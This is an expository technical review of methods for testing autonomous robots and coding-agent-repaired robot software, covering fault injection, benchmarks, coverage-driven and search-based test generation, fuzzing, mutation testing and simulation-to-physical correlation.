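Many causes can have the same effect on a program, so testers can reproduce the effect without predicting its cause. For example, they can delay a camera image to test for lateness that might come from a loose cable, an overloaded processor or a driver bug. Engineers call this fault injection. Robustness testing applies the idea to a program's inputs, using values that are invalid, extreme or badly timed.

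A household robot might contain this rule:

```
if distance_to_person < 1.0:
    speed = min(speed, 0.2)
```

Two tests, one with a person at half a metre and one with a person at two metres, cover both branches. But a faulty sensor driver may return NaN ("not a number"). In most programming languages, the comparison NaN < 1.0 is false, so the robot would stay at full speed however close the person was. A robustness test that included NaN as an input would catch this.

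*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes a tool that keeps a dictionary of normal and exceptional values for each data type. The tool feeds random combinations of these values into the software's interfaces while a separate monitor checks whether the robot stays within safe limits. In a project at Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre, such tests exposed mishandled NaN values, overflowing arrays, crashes when the clock jumped backwards, and race conditions. Injecting random delays could also have made the unlucky order of events on Deep Space 1 more likely to appear in ground tests.

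Koopman and Wagner state that robustness tests commonly find defects that extensive field testing missed. This is plausible, since field tests rarely produce corrupted data on demand, but their slides do not report how many defects the robustness tests found or missed. The tests also cannot determine how often a fault will occur in use. An input can also be wrong without looking wrong, as when someone bumps a camera and it keeps sending sharp, valid images from the wrong position.

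### Hidden hardware faults

SEAR includes tests with faults of this sort, taken from LIBERO-RIG, a benchmark that keeps each household task the same but alters the simulated robot or its set-up. Wang and colleagues froze programs that Opus 5 had developed with no faults present, then ran them under ten faults at three levels of severity. The table gives the percentage success rates on the validation states. Without a fault, the programs succeeded 98% of the time.

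| Fault | Moderate | Severe | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera shifted | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Direction of movement commands rotated | 96 | 95 | 90 |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 96 | 95 | 95 |
| Movements too strong or too weak | 95 | 86 | 67 |
| Robot base shifted | 93 | 79 | 61 |
| Table raised or lowered | 87 | 80 | 77 |
| Noise in the reported hand position | 73 | 37 | 4 |
| Scene camera with a different lens | 13 | 9 | 7 |
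| Scene camera moved | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Scene camera twisted | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The programs' success rate fell from about 90% with the scene camera untouched to about 9% with it altered because the programs used a fixed estimate of the camera's position. They could correct many other errors as they went because they located each object again before every movement. The tests started at the moderate level, so they don't show whether the programs would have tolerated a smaller bump.

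The researchers also tested whether a repair for one fault helps with others. They took the best program each agent had written while practising under a fault and ran it unchanged on the same task under different faults. Compared with the program the same model had written before encountering any fault, success at the moderate level rose by 10 points for DeepSeek, 3 for Gemini-3.6-flash and 2 for Opus 5, and fell by 4 for GPT-5.6-sol and 10 for Kimi-k3. At the two severe levels, which only Opus 5 and DeepSeek faced, repaired programs gained 7 to 10 points. Practising under one fault therefore did not reliably help with another. If this also holds outside the simulator, Koopman's heavy tail would be a serious problem for robots that repair one failure at a time.

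The agents did much better when they could practise under the new fault. With an hour per task and no library, Opus 5 scored 96.7% on 18 tasks that each had a hidden fault. At least five of those faults affected the scene camera, so an agent that failed every task with a camera fault could have scored at most 72%. The other models scored between 36.7% and 88.0%.

The repairs took time, however. Opus 5 typically needed 28 minutes to reach its first success, and the best of three separate 20-minute attempts scored only 30.6%. The agent also had a simulator to practise in and a judge to score its drafts. A robot whose camera shifts in someone's kitchen may have neither, and could keep failing while it looks for a repair.

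### An independent test of adaptation

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme called BRASS on software that adapts to changes in its surroundings. One of its projects used a simulated wheeled robot that had to visit several places in a building. An obstacle might block a corridor, or the battery might suddenly lose charge. The robot responded by choosing another route or changing its settings, for example by driving more slowly or finding its position with a less accurate method that used less power. It selected from configurations that its developers had provided and wrote no new code.

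Jamshidi, Cámara and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning*, describe how MIT Lincoln Laboratory independently evaluated the robot. Each test ran the same mission three times. In one run, nothing went wrong. In another, the surprise occurred and the robot followed a simple rule that sent it to the nearest charging station when its battery ran low. In the last, the surprise occurred and the robot used the full planner. The evaluators recorded a pass if the planner completed every task, a "degraded" result if it completed more tasks than the simple rule did but not all of them, and a failure if it completed fewer than the simple rule did.

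The laboratory ran more than 280 of these triples, but only 120 were valid. A test was invalid if the robot could not finish even without a surprise, if the simple rule handled the surprise, or if the test software failed. Battery tests were particularly hard to set up, because a large drain made the mission impossible for any system and a small one made it too easy.

In the obstacle tests, about 18% of results were degraded and 9% were failures. Even if all 120 valid tests had involved obstacles, a 9% failure rate would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 16%. Few battery tests were valid, and most of those passed.

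The rule for valid tests removes every mission that the simple rule completed, so these rates don't count missions where the planner would have failed and the simple rule succeeded. These failures would matter to an owner because a robot that adapts well to blocked corridors but overreacts to small battery losses might complete fewer missions overall. The developers had also designed the robot for blocked corridors and battery losses, and the evaluators varied the details of these events. The results are therefore better evidence about new instances of expected problems than about events nobody had anticipated.

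### Rewriting code after the physics change

*PACE-Bench* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair a program by rewriting it. It starts from 36 tasks in a two-dimensional physics simulator. For each task, a program builds a mechanism and controls it. The researchers then change conditions such as friction or the strength of materials so that the working program fails. For example, one vehicle drives well on rough ground but not on ice. Four altered versions of each task give 144 tests. The goal stays the same, but the agent is not told what changed. It has 20 attempts to revise the program using measurements from the simulator.

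The highest success rate on the full benchmark was 35.9%, from the small model Qwen3-14B using Reflexion, in which the model writes an analysis of each failure before trying again. The same model scored 32.0% with plain repeated attempts and 7.1% when it revised each draft up to five times without running it. A larger model, GPT-5.5, solved 16 of the 24 tests (exact 95% interval 45% to 84%) in the one category it attempted with the full 20 attempts.

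These percentages are higher than an owner would see in practice. Zhan and colleagues ran each test twice and counted it as solved if either run succeeded, so the success rate of a single run could be as low as half the published figure. They also excluded runs that produced no complete working program. However, they made the changes harder until a smaller model failed, so the benchmark does not estimate how often agents would cope with changes that occur naturally.

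Stored experience helped some models and hindered others. A memory method called ACE raised the success rate of the 8-billion-parameter model from 15.6% to 19.5%, but lowered that of the 14-billion-parameter model from 32.0% to 25.0%. The generated programs suggest that the drop occurred because ACE kept retrieving early designs that had worked moderately well, and the agent made small changes to them when it needed a different mechanism.

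Telling the agents exactly what had changed did not clearly help either. In two categories with about 48 tests, the best score was 17.9% without this information and 14.6% with it. Zhan and colleagues conclude that inventing a new mechanism is harder than working out what changed. The data are consistent with that, but the three-point gap amounts to only one or two tests, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

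Opus 5's much higher success under SEAR's hidden faults does not contradict these results, because both the models and the repairs differed. After someone moves a camera, the program can still grasp a bowl the old way once it has the right location, whereas a vehicle on ice may need a new design. Twenty failed attempts are also harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot the first could break the bowl.

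### Noticing that something is wrong

A robot that cannot repair itself quickly needs a safe way to stop. Koopman and Wagner propose a separate, simple "safing mission" for cars. When the main software fails, a backup has to work only for the few seconds it takes to stop in the lane or reach the side of the road. Testing this one response against many injected faults is much easier than testing a full mission against each of them. For a household robot, the equivalent might be to put its load on the nearest stable surface and switch off the arm.

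The robot also has to notice the problem and act on it. After Opus 5 knocked the letter S off the table, it wrote in its description of the scene that the word could no longer be completed. It still spent the remaining 7.5 hours and 62 of its 101 attempts on the task, and knocked off two more letters. A test for this ability would remove a necessary object and count how often the robot stops or asks for help.

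Testers also have to count false alarms. Suppose real surprises occur in one run in 1,000, and the robot stops in 90% of those runs but also in 1% of normal runs. About 11 of every 12 stops would then be false alarms, and the owner might turn the detector off. Testers need injected faults to measure the detection rate and ordinary runs to measure the false alarm rate. Some of the injected faults should be kinds that neither the developers nor the coding agent used when they built the detector.

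## How test suites for autonomous robots are built

A tester can set up a few dozen trials by hand, for example by wetting the floor, but a suite that covers thousands of combinations of people, objects and faults needs software to write, run and grade the tests. Chip designers already automate this work because a chip, like a robot, has many parts that act at the same time. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) applied the chip designers' method to a simulated robot that hands an object to a person.

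### A test bench for a handover

The handover starts when the person gives a voice command. The robot picks up the object and holds it out, and the person gives a second command when ready to take it. The robot then reads three sensors, which show whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. The robot should let go only if all three readings are positive.

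The test bench around this program has four parts, including a test generator and a driver. The test generator writes a script for the simulated person, such as "activate the robot, wait two seconds, say you are ready, look at the object". It sets the order of the actions before it fills in details such as the angle of the head. The driver runs the script in the simulator by moving the person's head and hand and producing the sensor signals. It also responds to the robot, for example by waiting for the robot's signal before the person speaks again.

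The checker is a set of small monitors, one for each requirement. For instance, whenever the code closes the gripper, a monitor measures the distance to the person's hand and records a failure if it is under 5 centimetres. The coverage collector records which lines of the robot's code ran and which requirements the monitors checked.

After running a batch of tests, engineers look for gaps in coverage. They may close a gap with more random tests, rules that steer the test generator towards it, or a test written specifically for it. But a gap can also come from a bug in the robot, a badly worded requirement or a test bench that cannot produce the situation. Araiza-Illan and colleagues expect engineers to make most of these judgements themselves because the feedback step is hard to automate.

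### Random, constrained and model-based tests

The Bristol team compared three ways to generate tests. The random generator strung together actions in any order. The constrained generator did the same but fixed the opening actions so that the robot always started. For model-based tests, engineers described the robot, the person and the sensors as a simplified set of states and transitions. A model checker, the kind of tool NASA used on Deep Space 1's software, then searched this model for a path that led to a particular event, such as the robot releasing the object. The person's actions along that path became the test.

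The table shows how many tests led the monitors to check each requirement.

| Requirement | 100 random tests | 100 constrained tests | 4 model-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if all sensors are positive | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep hold of it if any sensor is not | 33 | 87 | 1 |
| Decide within the time limit | 33 | 87 | 4 |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Do not close the gripper near a hand | 46 | 93 | 4 |

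None of the 200 random and constrained tests made the robot release the object, because it does so only if the person performs every step correctly and in order. Four model-based tests covered all five requirements, but no test of any kind found a violation, so the experiment shows a difference in coverage, not in the number of faults found. The random and constrained tests did reveal a weakness in the test bench. In a few of them, the person activated the robot so late that the simulation ended before a monitor finished its check.

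A follow-up, *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2016), added requirements on speed and did find faults. The robot's hand exceeded the limit of 250 millimetres per second in every run, so any test generator would have exposed that fault. One of the four model-based tests also made the robot hit the person while moving faster than the limit, which none of the other 200 tests did. But only the random tests caught the gripper closing too near a hand, in two runs out of 100.

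The follow-up also measured coverage over 33 combinations of what the person did and how the robot responded. Thirteen of them should be impossible if the code is correct. A new set of 100 random tests reached 7 of the other 20, and 160 model-based tests reached 11. The model-based tests had mostly missed cases in which the robot timed out, so the engineers shortened the time limits and generated 180 more, which reached 18. The last two combinations, in which the person never activated the robot or never gave the second command, had come up in 66 of the 100 random tests, so the combined suite covered all 20.

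### Learning which tests to run

In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) tried to automate the feedback step. Their robot hands a person four legs for a table. They modelled the robot and the person as belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that choose plans based on stored beliefs and goals. A tester controls an agent by giving it beliefs, for instance that it needs two legs or that it has become bored. The 38 possible beliefs can be combined into about 275 billion sets, most of which lead to uninformative tests.

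The researchers used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to choose the beliefs. It keeps a table of values Q(p, b), which estimate how useful it is to add belief b after the agents have carried out plan p. After each run of the model, it updates the entry by the rule

Q(p, b) ← (1 − α) × Q(p, b) + α × (reward + γ × highest Q at the next step)

where α controls how fast the estimates change and γ how much later rewards count. Runs that covered as many of the agents' plans as possible earned a reward of up to 100, and runs with poor coverage cost 100. The values settled after about 300 runs, which took three hours.

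| Source of the tests | Tests | Release requirement checked | Release too slow | Gripper closed near a hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs chosen by hand | 138 | 91 | 1 | 12 |
| Beliefs chosen by Q-learning | 134 | 24 | 0 | 11 |
| Beliefs chosen at random | 100 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Actions chosen at random, no agents | 100 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that learning clearly outperforms existing approaches in coverage, variety and automation. Their results support this for automation, since the learned tests reached the highest possible code coverage without anyone choosing beliefs by hand. The results for finding faults are less favourable. Random actions exposed the unsafe gripper in 20% of tests and the learned tests in only 8%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Only a test chosen by hand found the slow release. One possible reason is that the learning was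 rewarded for covering plans, while a person who ignores the handover procedure may be more dangerous than one who completes it.

### Searching for near misses

Search-based testing rewards a test for bringing the robot close to failure. A common version is a genetic algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Generate a set of random scenarios, each written as a list of numbers such as the positions and sizes of obstacles.
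2. Simulate each scenario and score it, for example by the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle.
3. Keep the scenarios with the smallest distances, mix their numbers and change some of them slightly.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

The distance is informative even when nothing goes wrong. If the robot passes one obstacle at 5 metres and another at 2 metres, both runs count as passes, but the search can build on the closer one. This search requires many simulations. According to slides from the engineering company Tessolve, *Model based UAV test case generation* (2025), 1,000 evaluations for a drone take about 100 hours in a full simulator, 1.5 hours in a simplified one and 65 seconds with a neural network that predicts the distance.

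Annual competitions compare test-generation tools on the same drone software. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which each tool could place up to four boxes around a drone's planned route and simulate up to 200 layouts per mission. A test counted if the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box. Closer passes earned more points, and extra boxes and longer flights reduced the score.

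WOGAN-UAV came first with 53.7 points over six missions. It trains a neural network to generate layouts that resemble those that have already caused trouble. TUMB, which explores a tree in which each level adds another box, came second with 52.0. A baseline greedy search scored 9.7. The large lead over the baseline is good evidence that both tools work better than greedy search, but the gap between the two depends heavily on the scoring. TUMB submitted 707 tests and WOGAN-UAV 414, but the organisers simulated at most 20 tests per tool and mission.

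Shrinah and Eder (2025) report in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* that their tool won both 2025 competitions. It relies on geometry instead of an evolutionary search. They had noticed that two boxes are enough to force the drone into an S-shaped path close to both. The generator puts one box across the route, with a third of its length on one side of the route so that the drone takes the shorter way round, and the other just beyond, at a right angle to the first. It picks the exact sizes and angles at random within limits and tries each layout in a simplified simulator. Only layouts that look dangerous go on to the full simulator, which is about ten times slower.

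In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) replaced the simplified simulator with a neural network. They trained it on 2,716 simulated layouts for a single straight flight, then rotated and shifted other missions to match that flight. When they used the network as a filter, 375 of 900 full simulations (42%) produced a close pass, compared with about 10% for the random layouts used in training.

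The comparison leaves out the simulations run to produce the training data. If random layouts always had a hit rate of 10%, the network would have to guide about 830 simulations before it found more close passes than random generation would with the same total number of simulations. The study used the network to guide 900, just past that point. The 10% also comes from the training flight, so the random generator's hit rate on the other missions is unknown. The network's predictions were less accurate on those missions, with a typical error of 0.7 to 1.5 metres compared with 0.5 metres on the training flight.

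Many close passes can come from the same fault. Under the 2026 rules, the new tool produced the most varied box layouts of four tools, but the variety of the resulting flight paths ranked third on one mission and last on the other two. Its tests may therefore keep exposing the same fault.

Failing tests also need reruns. A tool submits the layouts that looked worst in its own simulations, and some of them looked that bad only by chance. Shrinah and colleagues reassessed tests under the 2025 rules, averaging over three new simulations. This confirmed 58 of 60 tests from the neural-network tool, but only 24 of 57 from the 2025 winner. Another entry, *OptObstacles at the SBFT 2025 Tool* (2025), searched for small distances and for box positions likely to cause trouble. The reruns confirmed one of the 12 tests it submitted for the same three missions.

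### Fuzzing and property-based tests

A coverage-guided fuzzer alters saved inputs at random, runs the program on them and saves any that reach a new branch of the code. Fuzzing is very effective at finding crashes, since a crash is a failure no matter what the program is meant to do.

Branch coverage gives less guidance on a robot because its control loop runs the same code many times a second, whether the robot is flying well or about to crash. PGFuzz (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021), a fuzzer for drone autopilots, therefore turns written safety rules into formulas that measure how close the drone is to breaking each rule. It then alters commands, settings and conditions such as wind to bring the drone closer to a violation. It found 156 previously unknown bugs in three open-source autopilots. The method combines fuzzing with search, and it can only find violations of rules that someone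 has written down.

Property-based testing starts from a property, a statement that should hold for every input, such as "the gripper never closes within 5 centimetres of a hand". QuickCheck, a tool from 2000, made the method popular. It generates random inputs until one breaks the property, then tries to simplify that input. Suppose a script of twelve human actions makes the gripper close on a hand. The tool deletes one action and reruns the script. If the failure recurs, the tool leaves that action out and tries deleting another. The script might shrink to "activate the robot, reach for the object", which makes the fault easier for an engineer or a coding agent to find.

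The Bristol tests used the first half of this method, random scripts with monitors for general properties, and two of their 100 scripts exposed the unsafe gripper. Simplifying the scripts would have been harder because robot simulations can vary between runs. If a script fails in only half its runs, three reruns will all pass one time in eight, and the tool may then wrongly classify the deleted action as essential to the failure.

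### RoboVAST

Searches find individual failures, but they do not measure how often a robot fails across a planned range of conditions. RoboVAST, an open-source framework from July 2026, is meant to measure this. *ROBOVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario at three levels of detail. An abstract scenario names what can vary, such as the number of obstacles between a robot and its goal. A logical scenario adds the permitted values, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it. The robot, its environment and its task can all vary.

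A configuration file lists the steps that build the concrete scenarios. In one example, the framework generates a floor plan, picks a 15-metre route through it with two goals, and places 0.4 boxes per metre along the route. The order matters because the route has to fit the floor plan and the boxes have to fit the route. If there is no room for the boxes, the framework treats this as a failure to build the scenario, not a failure of the robot. If the file lists several values for several settings, the framework builds a scenario for every combination. Every random step has a fixed seed, so the same file produces the same scenarios.

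RoboVAST runs the scenarios using Kubernetes, a system that distributes jobs over a cluster of computers. Each repetition of a scenario is a separate job that downloads its files, runs the simulation and uploads the logs. Pasch and colleagues tested the navigation software of a small wheeled robot on five indoor maps. They simulated more than 1,800 hours of operation in about seven hours, using up to 1,920 processors.

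A test campaign in RoboVAST has two targets for completion. One is the share of valid scenarios that have run:

coverage = (concrete scenarios run / all valid scenarios) × 100%

The coverage figure for any list of situations depends on how finely testers divide continuous quantities such as distance. Testers also choose how many times to run each scenario. Pasch and colleagues planned 20 runs for each of 5,480 scenarios. With 20 runs, testers can estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 22 percentage points, which is enough to separate scenarios that nearly always fail from those that nearly always succeed.

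| Test set | Scenarios | Failed runs | Share of failures from scenarios that always failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from obstacles | 1,872 | 10,065 of 25,966 (39%) | 94% |
| Knowing its position despite poor laser data | 1,792 | 5,409 of 31,450 (17%) | 33% |
| Staying close to the best route | 1,816 | 609 of 32,323 (2%) | 35% |

In the obstacle tests, almost all failures came from scenarios that failed every time, so a few runs of each would have revealed nearly as much. In the laser tests, two thirds of the failures came from scenarios that sometimes succeeded, and a single run of each could easily have missed them. Testers could save time by running every scenario three times and then repeating only those with mixed results. However, a scenario that fails half the time would still give three identical results one time in four.

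A test suite can have many scenarios but little variety. The laser tests used 32 variants of each route, combining four levels of lost data, four levels of noise and one or two laps. The 1,792 scenarios therefore appear to contain only 56 different routes, which limits what the results show about performance on a new route.

The runs in the table also add up to only 89,739, well short of the 109,600 planned (20 runs of each of 5,480 scenarios). Most of the missing runs probably failed at startup, and Pasch and colleagues left those out because they did not involve the navigation software. Nearly a third of the planned obstacle runs are missing. If startup failed more often in crowded scenes, the 39% failure rate understates how often the robot would fail across the planned scenarios. A completion target should therefore count the valid runs of each scenario, not the runs launched.

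### Testing the tests with planted faults

A suite can reach its coverage target and still miss faults. Mutation testing measures how well the suite detects faults by planting them in the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "and" replaced by "or". The suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants detected. A test detects a mutant only if it runs the altered line, the change affects the result, and the test's check detects the difference.

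The function that limits carrying speed near people is a convenient example:

```
if person_near and (rim_grasp or hot_load):
    speed = min(speed, 0.2)
```

The four tests that gave it full modified condition/decision coverage can serve as the suite. Suppose each test requests a speed of 0.5 metres per second and checks only whether the robot slows down when it should.

| Mutant | Detected? |
|---|---|
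| "and" becomes "or" | Yes, the robot slows down with nobody near |
| "or" becomes "and" | Yes, it stays fast with a rim grasp and a cool load |
| The check for hot loads disappears | Yes, it stays fast with a hot load |
| "min" becomes "max" | Yes, it never slows down |
| 0.2 becomes 0.3 | No, it still slows down |
| The last line becomes "speed = 0.2" | No, the result is the same for a request of 0.5 |

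The score is four out of six. A stricter check, that the speed is at most 0.2 metres per second, detects the fifth mutant. The sixth is more dangerous because a robot moving past a child at 0.1 metres per second would speed up to 0.2. Detecting it requires a new test that requests 0.1 and checks that the robot does not go faster.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, for example when the tool changes "rim_grasp or hot_load" to "hot_load or rim_grasp". No test can detect these mutants, so a score below 100% does not always mean the suite is weak. Identifying these mutants can take a lot of work.

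Detecting a mutant on a whole robot also requires statistics. If the original program fails in a third of runs, one failure of a mutant doesn't show that the tests detected the change. Even if the original succeeds in all of 20 runs, a mutant has to fail at least 5 of 20 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Running 100 mutants through 50 scenarios 20 times each takes 100,000 simulations, about as many as the whole RoboVAST study. Developers can reduce this number by testing small functions without a simulator and saving full simulations for a few important mutants.

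Small random changes may not resemble the mistakes of a coding agent, which can leave out a whole mechanism, as happened when the robot swarm lost its fault detector. A self-modifying system's own history is a better source of mutants. Developers can undo an accepted repair, such as the speed limit for bowls held by the rim, or reintroduce a rejected change known to have caused damage, and check that at least one test fails.

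### When the tested code keeps changing

After a system edits its own code, the coverage records still describe the old version, and the models and neural networks used to generate tests may also be out of date. *Coverage-guided Intelligent Test Loop*, a 2016 paper by Kantert, Tomforde and colleagues, proposes a way to keep generating tests for self-organising systems, in which many software agents work out their structure while running.

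In this loop, a fuzzer chooses a configuration and a set of inputs. An executor runs the system with them and returns the outputs and a list of the branches that ran. If the run reached new code or failed, a test manager saves the configuration in a database. The manager also searches the database for parts of the code with low coverage and sends the matching configurations back to the fuzzer as starting points. The loop first tests each agent alone, then tests the agents together, using the saved configurations to focus on how they interact.

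For a self-modifying robot, the database would also have to record which version of the code produced each result. After every edit, the loop would rerun the saved tests to measure coverage of the new program, then direct the fuzzer to any new branches those tests missed. Tests that once exposed a fault should stay in the database even if they add no coverage, because a later edit may bring the fault back.

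Kantert and colleagues present a concept but no experiment, and the concept rests on two demanding assumptions. The first is that the same configuration produces the same run every time, which a simulator can sometimes guarantee but a physical robot cannot. The second is that the developers have a function that rates how well the system did. Without one, the loop can detect crashes and malformed messages but not whether the robot put the cup in the right place.

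Some generators would need more maintenance than others. The Bristol models follow the structure of the robot's code, so an engineer would have to revise them whenever an edit changed that structure. The neural network for drones learned from 2,716 simulations. Repeating them at Tessolve's rate of 1,000 per 100 hours would take about 270 hours, far too long for a program that changes every night. The simplified drone simulator is easier to update because it runs the autopilot's own planning algorithm, so testers could swap in the new version. An outdated network can still suggest tests, since the full simulator checks each one, but it may steer the search away from weaknesses that the edit created. Testers should therefore reserve some simulations for tests that the network did not choose.

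A growing database also takes longer to rerun. Suppose it holds 1,000 tests and an edit makes 10 of them fail. In random order, it takes about 91 tests on average to reach the first failure, or roughly nine hours at six minutes per test on one computer. A better order would start with tests of the edited code and tests that have often failed. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for tools that order simulated driving tests in this way. Only one tool entered, so the contest provides little evidence about which method works best.

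Kantert and colleagues also ask who tests a test system that adapts itself, but they offer no complete answer. This problem arises in practice. During Wang's kitchen experiment, people had to repair the testing system 113 times. One partial safeguard is to keep a fixed set of mutants that neither the coding agent nor the test loop can edit, and to run the suite on them after every change to the test system. If the suite stops detecting a mutant it used to detect, the tests have become weaker, even if the robot's success rate has gone up.

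## What simulated tests show about the physical robot

Pasch and colleagues simulated 1,800 hours of navigation in seven hours. One physical robot would have needed 75 days of non-stop driving, and someone would have had to move the boxes between runs. A simulated robot can't hurt anyone, and a simulator can return to the same starting state for paired comparisons. However, several of the 82 robotics developers surveyed in *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues) complained that they could not repeat a simulated test exactly. One cause is that messages between parts of the software can arrive in a different order.

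A simulator includes only what its developers modelled. The force between a fingertip and a wet bowl depends on details that most simulators approximate crudely. Simulated gripper pads don't wear out unless someone programs them to, and simulated cameras rarely get dirty. Some simulators pause the world while the robot's program computes, although a real cup would keep sliding during that time. Simulated people follow a script, so they may not reach for the bowl at the wrong moment as a real person might. One developer in the survey had a simulated vehicle with no tyre model, so it behaved unrealistically at higher speeds.

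About 84% of the developers surveyed had used simulation for testing. Of the 42 who had tried to automate such tests, 33 ran into difficulties. Twenty-eight developers had decided against simulation on at least one project, and 15 of them cited a lack of realism. Earlier interviews with 12 practitioners, in *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues), found much less use of simulation, and only one person mentioned automated simulated tests. The survey counted informal checks during early development as testing, which explains part of the difference. Both studies are older than today's coding agents, which need some form of automated test to practise thousands of times.

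Developers can use simulated results for three purposes, each of which requires different evidence:

- to find bugs that would also affect the physical robot
- to rank programs in the order that physical trials would
- to predict the physical success rate

### Finding the same bugs

The best evidence on bugs comes from ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, planes and ground vehicles. *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) searched more than 29,000 code changes, identified 228 bug fixes and worked out what it would take to trigger or observe each bug.

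| What the bug requires | Bugs out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| A particular configuration of the software | 81 |

Of the 228 bugs, 218 could be reproduced without physical hardware, although the researchers had expected most to be hard to reproduce in simulation. One bug prevented a drone from arming, or enabling its motors, if it had earlier received two arm commands in a row. A simulated test can expose this with four commands: arm, arm, disarm, arm.

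These counts show what a simulator could reveal to someone who already knows about the bug. A test suite would still miss many of the 81 bugs that depend on a particular configuration if it never tried the right ones. Classifying the bugs also involved judgement. Two researchers labelled them mostly by reading the fixes, and a third person settled their disagreements, which affected more than 150 of about 1,600 labels.

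The sample is probably biased towards simulation as well. It contains only bugs that someone noticed and fixed, and simple bugs are easier to notice. The study covered the code that controls each type of vehicle but not the shared libraries, where ArduPilot keeps its sensor drivers. Worn bearings and loose cables cause failures too, but they don't appear in a history of code fixes. The study therefore does not show that simulation would catch 96% of failures in the field.

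Simulated tests can serve as a first check on a coding agent's edits. One ArduPilot bug came from a missing "break" statement, which made a command to release the parachute also spin a motor. A coding agent could easily make a similar mistake, and a simulator can expose it without putting anyone near a propeller.

### Ranking programs and predicting success rates

To check whether a simulator ranks programs correctly, researchers run the same programs in simulation and on the physical robot, then calculate Pearson's correlation, r, between the two sets of success rates. It equals 1 if the pairs of rates lie exactly on a rising straight line and is around 0 if they have no linear relationship.

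Recent studies report high correlations between simulated and physical results, mostly for trained robot models rather than written code. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 for four models on three tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 physical trials. Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate the camera images a robot would see after each movement. *RoboWorld* (2026) used one of these and found a correlation of 0.989 with a physical leaderboard of eight models. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found 0.983 for six models, each with 90 matched sessions. But its network received each model's sequence of actions in advance, so the result may not apply when a robot has to react to the generated images.

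Simulated success rates can correlate strongly with physical ones and still be inaccurate. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator ranked three models correctly on each of two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below physical success in all but one case. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly higher than physical ones, so developers can't apply the same correction to every simulator. The correlations in *DREAM* are also based on only three models, and with three points even a correlation of 0.99 has a p-value of about 0.09.

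Combining results from easy and hard tasks can also make a simulator look better than it is. Suppose program A succeeds in 90% of physical trials on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while program B succeeds in 80% and 10%. The simulator reverses their ranking on both tasks, giving A 80% and 10%, and B 90% and 20%. The correlation between the four simulated success rates and their physical counterparts is still 0.96, because the simulator correctly shows that one task is much harder.

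Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) can reveal this problem. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it by finding, for each program, the largest gap in physical performance between that program and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averaging these gaps over all programs. In the example, MMRV is 10 percentage points on each task. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates MMRV separately for each task but pools 16 method-task pairs for its correlations.

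An acceptance test compares two versions of one program whose success rates may differ by only a few percentage points. It therefore needs a more precise ranking than most of these studies examine, since they compare separate models whose success rates are often far apart. *Interactive World Simulator* claims only that a model that does much better in simulation is likely to do better on the physical robot. That would be enough to choose between two very different designs, but not to confirm a three-point gain from one edit.

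### Correcting simulated trials with physical ones

A few physical trials can correct the bias in a large number of simulated ones. Suppose a frozen program succeeds in 85% of 1,000 simulated trials. The tester then picks 40 other layouts at random and runs each one both physically and in simulation. The program succeeds in 32 physical trials (80%) and 36 simulated ones (90%). The corrected estimate is

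simulated rate + (physical rate − simulated rate on the paired layouts) = 85% + (80% − 90%) = 75%

This is lower than the 80% from the physical trials alone because the 40 layouts were easier than average, at least in the simulator.

The simulator's benefit depends on how often the simulated and physical outcomes agree on the same layout. If they disagree on only four layouts, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, compared with 12 for the physical trials alone. Matching the 10-point margin without a simulator would take about 67 physical trials. But if the outcomes disagree on 12 layouts, with eight successes only in simulation and four only on the robot, the margin grows to about 17 points, and the tester would do better to use the physical trials alone.

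*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tested this method with 60 paired evaluations at a time. When the correlation between paired results averaged 0.72, the method reduced the number of physical evaluations needed by more than 25%, and at 0.59 it reduced it by more than 20%. The 0.59 correlation came from a model that picked up objects from four starting positions, one much harder than the others. When the researchers removed the hard position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no evaluations. The simulator had reproduced the difficulty of the hard position but could not predict which objects would be difficult to pick up from the other three.

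The method assumes that the physical and simulated layouts are random samples from the same distribution, and that this distribution matches the conditions in which the robot will be used. The experiment met this assumption only approximately, because the physical objects were about 120 kitchen items, mostly toys, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate library.

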